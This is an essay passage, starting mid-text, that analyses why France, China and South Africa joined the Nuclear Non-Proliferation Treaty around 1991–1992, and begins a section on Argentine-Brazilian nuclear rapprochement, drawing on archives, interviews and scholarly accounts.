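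Iraq's hidden nuclear programme is a weaker explanation for the decision to join. IAEA inspectors started work in Iraq only in May 1991, and Iraq did not admit to enriching uranium until July. Most of the alarming discoveries therefore came after Mitterrand's announcement. In April 1992 Cabanel reported that seven inspection missions had found equipment far more advanced than American intelligence had expected, including a nearly finished factory for making enrichment centrifuges. He wrote that Iraq might have been 12 to 18 months from a military nuclear capability when the war began.

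These discoveries probably did more to change how suppliers behaved as a group. At a meeting in October 1991, Germany proposed adding full-scope safeguards to the suppliers' guidelines, and Australia supported the proposal. By then Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the rule, and Italy said it would follow, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). The group adopted the rule in 1992.

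But full-scope safeguards had not stopped Iraq. Controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, addressed the problem more directly. The United States had tightened its licensing of such goods for 28 countries in March 1991, and the October meeting was part of the suppliers' work on a common dual-use policy.

The end of the Cold War removed much of the French case against the treaty. France had justified its independent nuclear force partly as a counterweight to the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and had objected to their joint control of the nuclear order. As the rivalry faded, membership no longer looked like submission to either. This helps to explain why France became more willing to take part from 1990 onwards, but not why Mitterrand acted in June 1991, because French officials were still considering a delay until 1994 after the Cold War order in Europe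 had collapsed.

German reunification is a plausible motive, but little evidence supports it. French officials in the 1960s had valued the treaty because it would keep West Germany from getting a bomb, and a larger Germany might have revived that concern. However, the reunification agreement France signed in September 1990 had already confirmed that the united country would remain bound by the NPT. Neither Dumas nor Cabanel gives Germany as a reason for joining. This is only weak evidence against the motive, because a French minister would hardly have admitted it in public, but the summaries of the confidential talks in May do not mention it either.

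The wish to shape the new order fits the timing best. In his plan, Mitterrand wanted the UN Security Council to endorse and perhaps harmonise the world's non-proliferation policies, and he called on its permanent members to set an example. France could hardly set one while refusing the main non-proliferation treaty. At the July summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, he opposed setting up a G7 working group on arms sales and proliferation and argued that the work belonged to the United Nations. France had a veto on the Security Council, unlike its fellow G7 members Germany and Japan.

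France also had a more specific nuclear interest in joining. *Nuclear Debates in France* (Yost, 1994) describes a school of thought, most prominently supported by Mitterrand, that relied more on diplomacy to prevent proliferation. Its supporters argued that stronger international institutions could make the recognised nuclear powers' arsenals more legitimate while discouraging other states from building their own. On that view, joining the treaty would help protect France's own arsenal.

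France probably joined because the end of the Cold War made joining acceptable, isolation in Europe made staying out awkward, and the diplomacy after the Gulf War gave Mitterrand an occasion. This explanation is mostly about prestige, although concern about new nuclear powers was real and made the occasion important. A change of regime played no part, because Mitterrand had been president since 1981.

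### "An essentially political gesture"

Cabanel called accession an essentially political gesture because it required almost nothing new of France. Dumas had told parliament that it would bring no additional constraints or inspections, and that the treaty did not legally restrict French nuclear tests. Much of the committee's recorded debate on the bill was about a suspension of those tests, which France had announced separately a week earlier.

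France had not made a new concession on disarmament either. It still refused to join nuclear arms reductions until the conditions Mitterrand set in 1983 were met, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 June 1991 vol 192 c415W* (1991). Those conditions included a much smaller gap between the superpowers' arsenals and everyone else's. Membership may have become more demanding. In a later statement published by the Acronym Institute, France acknowledged that by joining in 1992, and through the 1995 conference, it had accepted a commitment to "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.

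Cabanel argued that the gesture still had value because a treaty of this kind depends on universal membership, so each accession makes its rules more credible. By joining, France also replaced a promise it could reinterpret with what the US State Department called a "legally binding" commitment, and gained a vote in 1995 on whether to extend the treaty.

Better terms are unlikely to persuade a state in this position to join. The treaty already offered France its most favourable terms, and France still stayed out for more than two decades. Acting like a member made joining easy, because French practice needed little adjustment. But it may also have prolonged France's absence, because other governments already had most of what they wanted from France and so had less reason to press it to join.

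By 1991, membership had become more valuable to France. It wanted influence over non-proliferation policy, and its absence from the treaty had become an embarrassment among its European partners. France's announcement that it would join also left China as the only recognised nuclear power, and the only permanent member of the Security Council, that had not agreed to do so.

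## Why China joined after France announced that it would

Premier Li Peng told Japan's visiting prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, on 10 August 1991 that China had decided "in principle" to sign the treaty. Chinese officials had been debating membership for more than three years by then, and they had reasons to join apart from France's decision, which Mitterrand had announced ten weeks earlier.

### How China's position softened in the 1980s

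When Deng Xiaoping began opening China to foreign trade in the late 1970s, the government was still hostile to non-proliferation agreements. Sha Zukang, an ambassador who later represented China at the treaty's 1995 conference, explained why in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). China had played no part in negotiating the treaty, which other states concluded before Beijing entered the United Nations, and it had lived for decades under Western sanctions and the threat of nuclear attack. Sha credited Deng's opening with changing this attitude, because China then established relations with nearly all the major powers.

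Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on Chinese policy from 1980 to 2001, traces China's earliest non-proliferation pledges to trade talks with the United States. In 1981 the two countries began negotiating an agreement that would let China buy American nuclear technology. The American negotiators made clear that they expected China to join the IAEA first, and Britain and France demanded the same. China joined in 1984 and promised to put its nuclear exports under inspection. Its senior leaders then clarified the new policy in a series of public statements, as the United States had requested. Medeiros thinks the American condition probably hastened China's entry into the IAEA, but membership was already normal for any country that wanted to trade in nuclear goods.

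The 1985 trade agreement did not take effect, because China was still helping Pakistan's nuclear programme and Congress imposed restrictions. China also continued to reject the NPT as unfair, although on paper it had already accepted most of what the treaty required of a nuclear-weapon state. It was refusing on principle, even though it would have given up almost nothing by joining. According to Medeiros, officials in China's small arms-control community noticed in the mid-1980s that this position was odd, and by late 1987 or early 1988 they had begun a closed debate about joining.

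China meanwhile accepted several related agreements. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field* lists a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, signed in September 1988, and a convention on protecting nuclear material, which China joined in February 1989. In February 1991 China joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed. These steps were easy because, as Gill and Medeiros point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, the seabed treaty and similar agreements did not really restrict China's arsenal or how China deployed it. But the same was true of the NPT, and China took all three steps before France announced that it would join.

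In 1968 the *People's Daily* dismissed the NPT as a thoroughly unequal treaty. In the spring of 1990 Zou Yunhua, a colonel and prominent arms control expert in the People's Liberation Army, published an article that Medeiros quotes at length. She wrote that many members thought the treaty had defects, but that it was still "the pillar" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That August China, like France, sent diplomats to observe the treaty's fourth review conference.

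### From Tiananmen to accession

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing, around Tiananmen Square. The killings left China diplomatically isolated. Japan, which had been providing about 70 per cent of China's development aid, suspended much of it. From early 1990 China tried to regain its standing abroad, and one of its first moves was to abstain rather than veto the Security Council resolution authorising force against Iraq.

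Non-proliferation was a particularly awkward subject for Beijing in the spring of 1991. Newspapers reported that China was building a reactor in Algeria without IAEA inspection, while Congress was debating whether to renew China's normal trading terms with the United States. On 3 June, France announced that it would join the NPT. A Chinese diplomat told Medeiros that France had given Beijing no warning. Later that month, Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, that they were "seriously considering" signing. Medeiros reads this as diplomatic code meaning that a decision was coming soon.

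Kaifu's visit in August gave China a good occasion to announce that it would join. He was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come to Beijing since the killings, and he had made arms sales and nuclear proliferation a main item on his agenda. During the visit Japan offered $1.5 million in flood relief, and the two governments discussed some $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects. Li declared relations back to normal. China could have told Bartholomew in June that it would join, but by waiting for Kaifu it made a success of a visit that mattered more to its recovery.

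According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, Li said the decision would promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but he did not explain how or say when China would sign. A Foreign Ministry spokesman added that China would attach no conditions.

Chinese legislators approved the decision to join on 29 December. Observers saw the vote as important progress towards the arms control cooperation that Western governments wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers*. China deposited its instrument of accession in London on 9 March 1992, nearly five months before France did.

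When China joined, it issued what Sha called a statement of reservations. He told Heilmann that behind it were complaints that the treaty was discriminatory, fell short of complete disarmament, and did not require nuclear-armed states to promise never to use their weapons first. Since the Foreign Ministry had ruled out conditions, the statement presumably recorded disagreement without trying to change China's obligations, which let China join without withdrawing its old criticism.

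### The last-outsider effect

The last-outsider effect is that each accession makes it harder for the remaining states to stay outside. While France stayed out, China could point to a respectable Western democracy with nuclear weapons that also rejected the treaty. Once France agreed to join, China would have to defend its refusal alone, and governments that had been pressing both countries could concentrate on China.

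After France announced that it would join, China was the only recognised nuclear power still outside the treaty, though India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina and Brazil had not joined either. The effect of being the last one outside depends on which states a government compares itself with. India's refusal was little help to a Chinese government that wanted the world to treat it as a responsible great power.

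The dates fit this effect well. France's announcement apparently surprised Beijing, Chinese officials were hinting at a decision within weeks, and Li spoke in public two months later. But the dates would also fit a government that had nearly decided and was waiting for Kaifu's visit. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence that the prospect of being alone changed what Chinese leaders did, or at least when they did it.

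Medeiros concludes that France's decision was "not a determining factor", contrary to the usual view. He argues that it raised the prospect of further isolation for China and probably accelerated a decision that was "already inevitable". His main evidence is that Beijing had been debating whether to join since about 1988. China's sending of observers in 1990 also supports his view.

"Inevitable" seems too strong. Governments can debate a treaty for years without joining it, and sending observers did not commit China to anything. Less than a month before Mitterrand's announcement, French officials were still considering a delay until 1994, and China might also have waited for the 1995 conference. France's announcement may have brought China's accession forward by a few months or by several years, and the interviews do not show which. It is much less likely that China would have stayed out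 for good without the announcement.

The evidence is better for a slower form of the effect, driven by developing countries joining the treaty. China had claimed to speak for these countries when it attacked the treaty in 1968. Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia were among those that joined during the 1980s, and each accession made it harder to argue that the treaty was an imposition on the weak. Zou's 1990 article cited the growing membership as a sign that most states without nuclear weapons wanted the bargain. Chinese officials gave Medeiros the same reason a decade later, and the 1990 article shows that it was not just an explanation they found afterwards. Sha also recalled that China changed its position because "the trend was very clear", although he mainly meant the series of arms control agreements between the two blocs.

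Sha's story about the 1995 conference shows how this kind of argument could work inside the Chinese government. Shortly before the conference, Beijing decided to support extending the treaty for only 25 years. Sha wanted an indefinite extension, and he told his superiors that more than 90 states were already sponsoring one. Many were small developing countries on excellent terms with China, and he argued that it would be politically wrong to oppose them. The government reversed its decision. This account gives Sha credit for the reversal, and it comes from an interview 21 years later in which he also misdated China's accession by a year. But he was well placed to know which arguments his superiors took seriously.

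After France's last nuclear test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing while states negotiated a complete ban. Gill and Medeiros argue that international pressure, especially from the developing world, did much to bring China to sign the ban that year. Yet China, even though it was alone, went on testing until July, and stopping meant a real loss to its weapons scientists. Joining the NPT required no comparable sacrifice, so weaker pressure could have been enough to bring China in.

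### Other reasons for joining

China's wish to repair its image after Tiananmen probably explains its 1991 decision better than France's announcement does. Medeiros calls this wish the proximate cause and says that it weighed particularly with senior leaders. It explains both the timing and why China chose to tell Kaifu. The two explanations overlap, because becoming the last nuclear power outside the treaty would have damaged China's image further. But China would have had reason to join even if France had stayed out. The government could hardly satisfy its Western critics on human rights without endangering its own rule, whereas joining the NPT required little of it, and its officials had already prepared the case for joining.

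American pressure on China to sign is well documented, but there is less evidence that it worked. The Los Angeles Times described getting China to sign as a major goal, and possibly the main one, of Bartholomew's visit in June. Medeiros nevertheless lists NPT membership among the changes that American policy did not influence, although he thinks it sped up China's entry into the IAEA. His judgement carries some weight because the rest of his thesis argues that American policy was the most important cause of China's changing behaviour.

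Medeiros's own evidence complicates that finding, however. The United States had made NPT membership a condition for putting the 1985 trade agreement into effect, and he reports that this won support for joining from China's nuclear industry, which wanted American reactors. That was an American incentive, though not a new one. His finding of "no influence" is more convincing if it means that no particular American initiative was decisive.

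The commercial motive was probably secondary. The nuclear industry had held its hopes since the agreement was made, so they do not explain why China acted in 1991. Joining the treaty did not fulfill them quickly either. In 1996 and 1997, Washington and Beijing were still negotiating how to activate the agreement. An earlier study by the political scientist Hu Weixing argued that the nuclear industry was central to changing Chinese policy. Medeiros replies that the industry's motives were mixed, because many of its companies were also eager to keep selling abroad.

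Some Chinese experts had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China itself. A 1988 article argued that the treaty could help to stop Japan or Taiwan from acquiring them. Zou warned in 1990 that designs, know-how and equipment were leaking onto the world market. These articles appeared well before the French announcement, so their authors were not justifying a decision already made. But Japan was already a member, and the government on Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, so China's accession could restrain them only indirectly, by strengthening the treaty before members voted on its future in 1995. China's help to Pakistan as a counterweight to India suggests that Chinese leaders objected to some new nuclear powers much more than to others.

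Chinese officials told Medeiros that a series of agreements, reached as relations between the superpowers improved, had weakened their objections in principle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first was the American and Soviet declaration of 1985 that neither side could win a nuclear war. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987, and an agreement limiting conventional forces in Europe in 1990. A senior military expert told him that the slowing of the arms race was especially important in winning the armed forces' support for joining. This is the clearest case of events outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty weakening a Chinese objection to it.

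These arguments would have had little effect without people to make them. China had few arms control specialists when it joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980, and taking part forced it to train more. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), the physicist Li Bin describes how Chinese nuclear experts gradually began regular exchanges with foreign colleagues from the 1980s onwards. These specialists could explain to their superiors that the treaty would not affect China's arsenal. But they were still a small group in 1991, and the Foreign Ministry had no separate arms control department until 1997. It seems likely that the experts made joining an option and that leaders, with Tiananmen in mind, chose it.

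### How Medeiros and Zhang reached their findings

Medeiros spent ten months of 2000 at a research institute in Beijing. He interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars, some of whom had taken part in the decisions, and more than 30 Americans. He also read Chinese specialist journals and internal documents that Western scholars had not used. He complains that several earlier explanations of China's accession used no Chinese sources.

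Medeiros acknowledges the main weaknesses of his method. Officials may remember selectively or flatter themselves, and some policy changes had so many causes that it is hard to measure the effect of each. His Chinese interviewees are also anonymous, so other scholars cannot easily check what they told him. A Chinese official would probably rather say that Beijing had recognised the treaty's value than that France had embarrassed it into joining, which is a reason to be a little cautious about how firmly Medeiros plays down the French announcement.

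Zhang (2015), in *From Opponent to Proponent*, covers a longer period, starting with China's opposition to non-proliferation in 1963. Zhang's doctoral research on the same subject used Chinese and American archives and more than 20 interviews with Chinese officers, retired ambassadors, officials, scholars and defence industry leaders, and some with Americans. Zhang divides the policy change into four smaller shifts and argues that each had its own motives and was rational for China at the time.

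Medeiros and Zhang both deny that one cause explains every step, and both describe China as often reacting to American concerns. They differ over what connects the steps. Medeiros argues that it was mainly persistent American pressure and inducement, with the NPT as an exception. *The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* also includes American initiatives among the causes of China's wider change, alongside China's image, its relations with Washington and the threat from proliferation. Zhang argues that China's own calculation of its interests connects the steps, with American demands as one input.

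Zhang's claim is difficult to test, because joining could have been rational for image, trade or security reasons. It is more informative about the years of refusal. Medeiros presents China's opposition as ideological, which is why officials could later find it odd that the country was rejecting a treaty that required it to give up nothing. Zhang has called that opposition "a rational policy with an ideological mask" in conference talks listed by the University of North Carolina Wilmington.

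If Zhang is right, China stopped refusing to join once refusal no longer served a purpose. But the debate about joining lasted more than three years after officials noticed that China would give up almost nothing by becoming a member. Zhang argues that such delays happened because habits of thought left over from Mao's time kept China from acting promptly on its interests. Medeiros's evidence fits that explanation, since specialists in Beijing had prepared the case for joining well before the leadership had an urgent reason to accept it.

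## Why South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined

Unlike France and China, South Africa had to give up its six nuclear devices to join. Giving up an existing weapon or weapons programme is called rollback.

Dismantling the bombs and joining the treaty were separate decisions. South Africa could have destroyed its bombs and stayed outside the treaty, or joined and hidden them. In the CIA memorandum *South Africa and Nuclear Proliferation*, dated 15 March 1990, American analysts considered the possibility of hidden bombs. They also thought South Africa might declare itself a nuclear-weapon state, which would have required a change to the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk had confirmed the order to end the programme 17 days before the memorandum. A full explanation has to cover both decisions, because a good reason for scrapping bombs is not necessarily a reason for letting in inspectors.

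### Six bombs meant to bring American help

South Africa's white minority government built the bombs during a war on its northern frontier. After Portugal's African empire collapsed in the mid-1970s, Cuban troops arrived in Angola with Soviet support. South Africa, which controlled neighbouring Namibia, sent its own forces into Angola with secret American backing, but Congress soon ended that support. Foreign governments were also restricting arms sales to South Africa because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation. Its leaders concluded that nobody would help them if they were attacked.

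Stumpf (1995), who headed the state Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, described a three-stage strategy. At first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other powers that it had one. If they did not intervene, it would consider announcing the bomb or testing one underground. P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, expected that "the Yanks will come running", according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a scholarly chapter on foreign pressure against the programme.

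The strategy never got beyond the first stage. The bombs were the simplest kind, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Stumpf put the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million. A seventh device was unfinished when de Klerk ended the programme.

### From the Vienna talks to accession

Botha's government began talks about joining while it was still building bombs. In 1987 the IAEA's board voted 22 to 12 to suspend South Africa. That September, before the agency's full membership could confirm the suspension, Botha announced he was ready to negotiate about signing the treaty, and the agency put off its decision. In July 1988 his government asked the three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) for talks, which began in Vienna in August. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, link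 the request to a growing fear that the war in Angola would escalate.

A settlement removed that danger. On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Namibia would become independent and that 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. Botha still kept the bombs, and South Africa built another in 1989. But he had a stroke that January, and resigned as party leader in February and as president in August. De Klerk replaced him and won a general election in September.

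Stumpf recalled that de Klerk told a few ministers and officials that month that he wanted South Africa to become a full democracy, and to dismantle its bombs and join the treaty. Democracy meant freeing Nelson Mandela and legalising his movement, the African National Congress (ANC). In November, de Klerk approved a plan to dismantle the bombs. The plant that made weapons-grade uranium closed on 1 February 1990, and the next day de Klerk announced his political reforms to parliament. He confirmed the end of the weapons programme in writing on 26 February. Technicians began taking the first bomb apart in July and had essentially finished dismantling all six by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July.

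### Why accession took another sixteen months

The delay after the February order was partly practical, because the government wanted to destroy the bombs and hide that they had ever existed. *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989*, by the foreign ministry official Richard Carter (1989), records the AEC's advice. The corporation warned that inspectors would find traces of weapons-grade uranium even after a three-year clean-up, so it suggested that South Africa admit making the uranium but never admit making weapons. Converting the bomb cores back into gas and destroying some of the records would take 12 to 18 months. De Klerk accepted this approach and did not disclose the bombs until 1993. If South Africa had joined in early 1990, inspectors might have arrived while the bombs were still intact.

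De Klerk's government also feared a coup by right-wing white opponents of its reforms and the loss of conservative voters, as Robin Möser, a historian of the programme, explains in the Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021). Signing the treaty, as foreign governments had demanded for years, could easily look like surrender. *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991* (Möser, 2024) describes how foreign ministry officials revised their strategy so that de Klerk could present joining to these opponents as worthwhile.

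In March 1990 South Africa told the depositary governments that it would sign the treaty if Zambia, Mozambique, Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia undertook to do the same, according to *South Africa's Position Regarding Entry into the KSV* (1991), a top-secret paper by the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (KSV is the treaty's Afrikaans abbreviation). South Africa added in confidence that it would accept inspections by August 1991 even if it had not joined. In Geneva on 2 May, the depositary governments reported that each neighbour wanted South Africa in the treaty, but none would join together with it, and none would take any initiative until it had signed.

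South Africa nevertheless kept the condition for several more months. Mozambique joined on 12 September 1990, and five days later South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, declared that his country was prepared to join "in the context of an equal commitment" by the region's other states. His statement, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from South Africa* (1990), reached delegates during the agency's General Conference in Vienna. The timing was probably deliberate, because in June South African officials had asked the depositary governments to help prevent drastic action against the country's position in the agency. De Klerk made the same case to Washington on 31 August. In *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990), he affirmed his commitment to disarmament and suggested a nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to the archive's summary.

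None of the five neighbours had a nuclear weapons programme, so their signatures would have done little for South Africa's safety. Its demand that they join first makes more sense as political cover at home and as a bargaining position. In February 1991 Angola had given no sign that it would join soon, yet South Africa went ahead five months later. By then it could point to some success, since other states in the region had joined. President Bush mentioned this when he welcomed South Africa's decision on 28 June (*Statement on South Africa's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Bush, 1991).

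Waiting also made membership more valuable. When South African officials met the three depositary governments in December 1989, those governments could offer little market access or technical help while apartheid remained. They had more to offer once de Klerk had carried out most of his promised reforms.

### The receding threat

Stumpf argued that the bombs became unnecessary once the external threat had gone. De Klerk gave parliament the same reason in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), citing the Cuban withdrawal and the end of the Cold War. This explanation fits well with the bombs' purpose, which was to draw the United States into a conflict with Soviet-backed forces. By 1988, Washington and Moscow were jointly brokering the peace.

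If the decision had depended only on the threat, Botha should have ended the programme soon after the settlement of December 1988, but he did not do so in the roughly eight months he had. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was ill for much of that time and nobody knew whether he would return to full-time work. The fall of the Berlin Wall cannot have prompted de Klerk's decision, because it came in November 1989, two months after he had told officials what he intended to do. The Soviet Union still existed when South Africa joined the treaty.

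South Africa's Department of Foreign Affairs had also argued against the bombs before the settlement, for reasons that did not depend on the Cubans leaving. In *A Balanced Approach to the NPT* (1 September 1988), its officials pointed out that the policy of nuclear ambiguity had not stopped ANC attacks and had brought more foreign pressure. They asked what target a nuclear weapon could have in such a sparsely populated region. They also feared that the superpowers might strike first if South Africa ever revealed its bombs.

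But the ministry could not win the argument in 1988. According to Van Wyk and Möser, the settlement strengthened the ministry, which the military had previously sidelined, because its minister, Pik Botha, had led the negotiations. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the changed situation had "robbed" possible opponents of their arguments for keeping the weapons. By 1989 even the arms manufacturer Armscor had lost its commitment to the bombs and saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems.

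The end of the threat therefore seems to have allowed de Klerk to dismantle the bombs more than it motivated him to. It explains much less about why South Africa joined the treaty, because a government can quietly scrap useless bombs without opening its uranium plants to foreign inspectors.

### Keeping the bomb from an ANC government

White leaders may have destroyed the bombs so that a black-led government would not inherit them. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats racist fear of handing the weapons to the ANC as the clearest of several domestic motives.

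The best contemporary evidence is Carter's memorandum of November 1989. According to van Wyk and Möser, it shows that the AEC wanted South Africa to join as soon as possible because the ANC might take power. At least one of the organisations responsible for the programme was thus already planning for a change of government while Mandela was still in prison and the ANC was still illegal. The CIA also expected de Klerk to settle the nuclear question before a new constitution substantially affected white control of the security forces, but this was an outside forecast, and the CIA did not claim to know his motives.

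Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, later confirmed that he had feared the weapons might reach the ANC, particularly because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Stumpf and Pik Botha both believed that some ANC leaders wanted a nuclear capability.

The ANC's public record gave little support to this belief. *The African National Congress and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020) traces the movement's opposition to nuclear weapons to the 1950s, and its campaign against the apartheid government's programme through its years in exile. After 1994 the ANC government continued to support non-proliferation. This does not disprove the motive, because officials could have acted on a mistaken fear, and some of them had spent decades regarding the ANC as an instrument of Moscow.

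It is much less certain that de Klerk shared this fear. Van Wyk and Möser report that he never gave the risk of an ANC bomb as a reason for his decision, which is not the same as denying that it was one. Stumpf went further, saying of de Klerk's decision that "this was not the factor". According to Stumpf, de Klerk did not expect the ANC to use the bombs irresponsibly. He wanted to avoid complicating an already difficult transfer of power, because whites would have been angry about handing over the weapons and foreign governments might have distrusted a Mandela government that had them.

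In both versions that Stumpf distinguishes, de Klerk destroyed the bombs because he did not want the next government to have them. The versions differ only over whether he distrusted the ANC or feared the handover itself.

Unlike the end of the war, this explanation also gives a reason for joining the treaty. South Africa kept a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium after it dismantled the bombs, so a later government could have built new ones. Under full-scope safeguards, that government would have had to cheat or openly leave the treaty to do so. But de Klerk kept the uranium to make medical isotopes when he could have tried to sell it abroad, which suggests that denying the ANC a bomb was not the overriding aim.

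### Isolation and nuclear trade

De Klerk said he wanted to make South Africa a respected country again. Stumpf recalled an instruction to win "the maximum amount of international credibility" by joining. In his 1993 speech, de Klerk called the bombs an obstacle to better foreign relations. The foreign ministry had already argued in a secret 1988 paper, before his presidency, that national pride would gain more from international respect than from a bomb. Before South Africa joined, the CIA identified isolation, sanctions and the yearly threat of expulsion from the IAEA as the main pressures on de Klerk. The ministry's paper and the CIA's assessment show that he did not simply invent the motive afterwards.

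Isolation had become expensive. Between 1975 and 1991 South Africa's economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year while its population grew by 3 per cent. In December 1989, after a bleak economic briefing, de Klerk told his cabinet that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but would face more sanctions, sabotage and terror. He wanted to start negotiating before his government's position weakened.

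But South Africa had been isolated since the 1970s, so isolation alone cannot explain why it joined in 1991. By then, joining could finally help end that isolation. Stumpf wrote that membership would have been worthless without fundamental political reform, because other governments would have continued to shun South Africa over apartheid. De Klerk was the first leader prepared to give up both apartheid and the bombs.

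Most of the improvement in South Africa's standing came from political reform. In September 1990, ten months before the country joined the treaty, Bush welcomed de Klerk to the White House as the first South African leader to visit the United States in more than 40 years (Bush 1990). Although Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day South Africa joined, the law that imposed them, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, set five conditions for lifting them, all concerning political reform. These included freeing political prisoners and repealing two of the central apartheid laws. De Klerk had met the last condition by June 1991.

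Joining did bring rewards in the nuclear field. The same American law banned nuclear cooperation with South Africa until it signed the treaty, and de Klerk said in 1993 that accession had led the United States to lift its nuclear sanctions. South Africa also returned to the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991 after 12 years away.

The nuclear industry had less to gain from exports than might appear, because the AEC thought its enriched uranium would be too expensive for the world market. It closed its larger enrichment plant in 1995 because of high costs. An uncompetitive process was also hardly worth protecting from industrial spies, which weakened the old commercial argument against inspection. Van Wyk and Möser list the uranium's high price among the AEC's reasons for turning towards the treaty.

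Of the four explanations, the desire to end isolation best accounts for joining. Other governments could reward South Africa for joining, which was public, but not for dismantling its bombs in secret. To join, it had to dismantle them as well.

### American threats and assurances

American pressure had failed for more than a decade before de Klerk took office. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and kept the money South Africa had already paid. The 1978 American law on full-scope safeguards also blocked fuel for the Koeberg power station. South Africa made its own fuel and continued to build bombs.

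*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* attributes this failure to an "assurance dilemma". A threat works only if its target believes giving in will end the punishment. South African leaders found the threats credible and painful, but they expected foreign governments to keep punishing them for apartheid even if they signed the treaty. André Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, summed up the reasoning after a crisis in 1977: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

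That crisis was also the clearest American success. A Soviet satellite had spotted preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert, and American diplomats confronted South Africa with photographs. President Jimmy Carter wanted above all to prevent a test and was willing to let South Africa save face by lying about its plans. South Africa abandoned the site but continued its bomb program in greater secrecy.

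Later American governments could not promise that signing would bring relief. Ronald Reagan tried a friendlier approach, but Congress passed the 1986 sanctions over his veto. That year his nuclear ambassador told Pik Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. In February 1987 South Africa broke off talks with the IAEA about inspecting its larger enrichment plant, and cited the sanctions as a reason not to join the treaty. The complaint was accurate, but it was also partly an excuse, since officials had privately planned to drag out the talks as long as possible.

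By 1991 the United States could reward South Africa, mainly because de Klerk had changed South African policy while the American conditions stayed the same. Leaders also do not seem to have focused on the treaty at every meeting. Margaret Thatcher did not raise it when she received de Klerk in May 1990, according to Hansard (1990), although her foreign secretary raised it with Pik Botha.

American pressure still mattered, because sanctions helped make apartheid unaffordable and contributed to de Klerk's political reforms, which then made joining the treaty worthwhile. Stumpf thought that pressure had become counterproductive once the United States cut off fuel, because the United States then lost what little influence it had over the programme. He was not neutral, since he led an organisation that the cutoff had hurt, but South Africa built its bombs in the years that followed, which supports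 his view.

### What the participants' accounts leave open

De Klerk's decision to end white minority rule links most of these motives. It raised the prospect of an ANC government, meant that joining the treaty could improve South Africa's standing, and met the conditions for ending sanctions. Only the settlement in Angola was independent of it. The motives are very hard to separate by date because de Klerk told his officials about this decision and the new nuclear policy at the same meeting.

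De Klerk's later explanations do not separate them either. He shared the 1993 Nobel Peace Prize with Mandela and had strong reason not to say he had disarmed to keep bombs away from Mandela's party. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) maintains that he never really accepted the case for the weapons. But van Wyk and Möser note that, as minister responsible for mining, he sat on the cabinet committee that managed the move to weapons production. He may have had private doubts at the time, but nothing in their evidence shows that he acted on them before 1989.

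It is unclear whose idea the policy was. De Klerk wrote in 2013 that Pik Botha had urged him to free Mandela and give up the bombs. Stumpf remembered de Klerk announcing the same two steps as his own programme in September 1989. Both accounts could be true if Botha had spoken to de Klerk before then.

The dismantling plan required officials to destroy the weapons programme's internal papers, which might have answered some of these questions. Much of the surviving evidence comes from the foreign ministry and foreign governments, which cared most about South Africa's international position. Their focus may make the wish to end isolation look stronger, compared with fear of the ANC, than it was.

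## How Argentina and Brazil inspected each other before joining

Argentina and Brazil had secret enrichment plants to open to inspectors, but no bombs to dismantle. They began showing each other their sensitive plants in 1986, put them under a joint inspection agency in 1992 and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities in 1994. They joined the treaty only after that, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

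### Rivals with a common policy

Argentina and Brazil competed for leadership of South America but had not fought each other since the 1820s. In *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, Carasales (1995) thought their nuclear rivalry had less to do with security than with keeping up with a competitor. He was an Argentine ambassador who relied mainly on his own experience and talks with the negotiators. At the IAEA, both countries claimed the board seat reserved for the region's most advanced nuclear state, and they eventually agreed to take turns.

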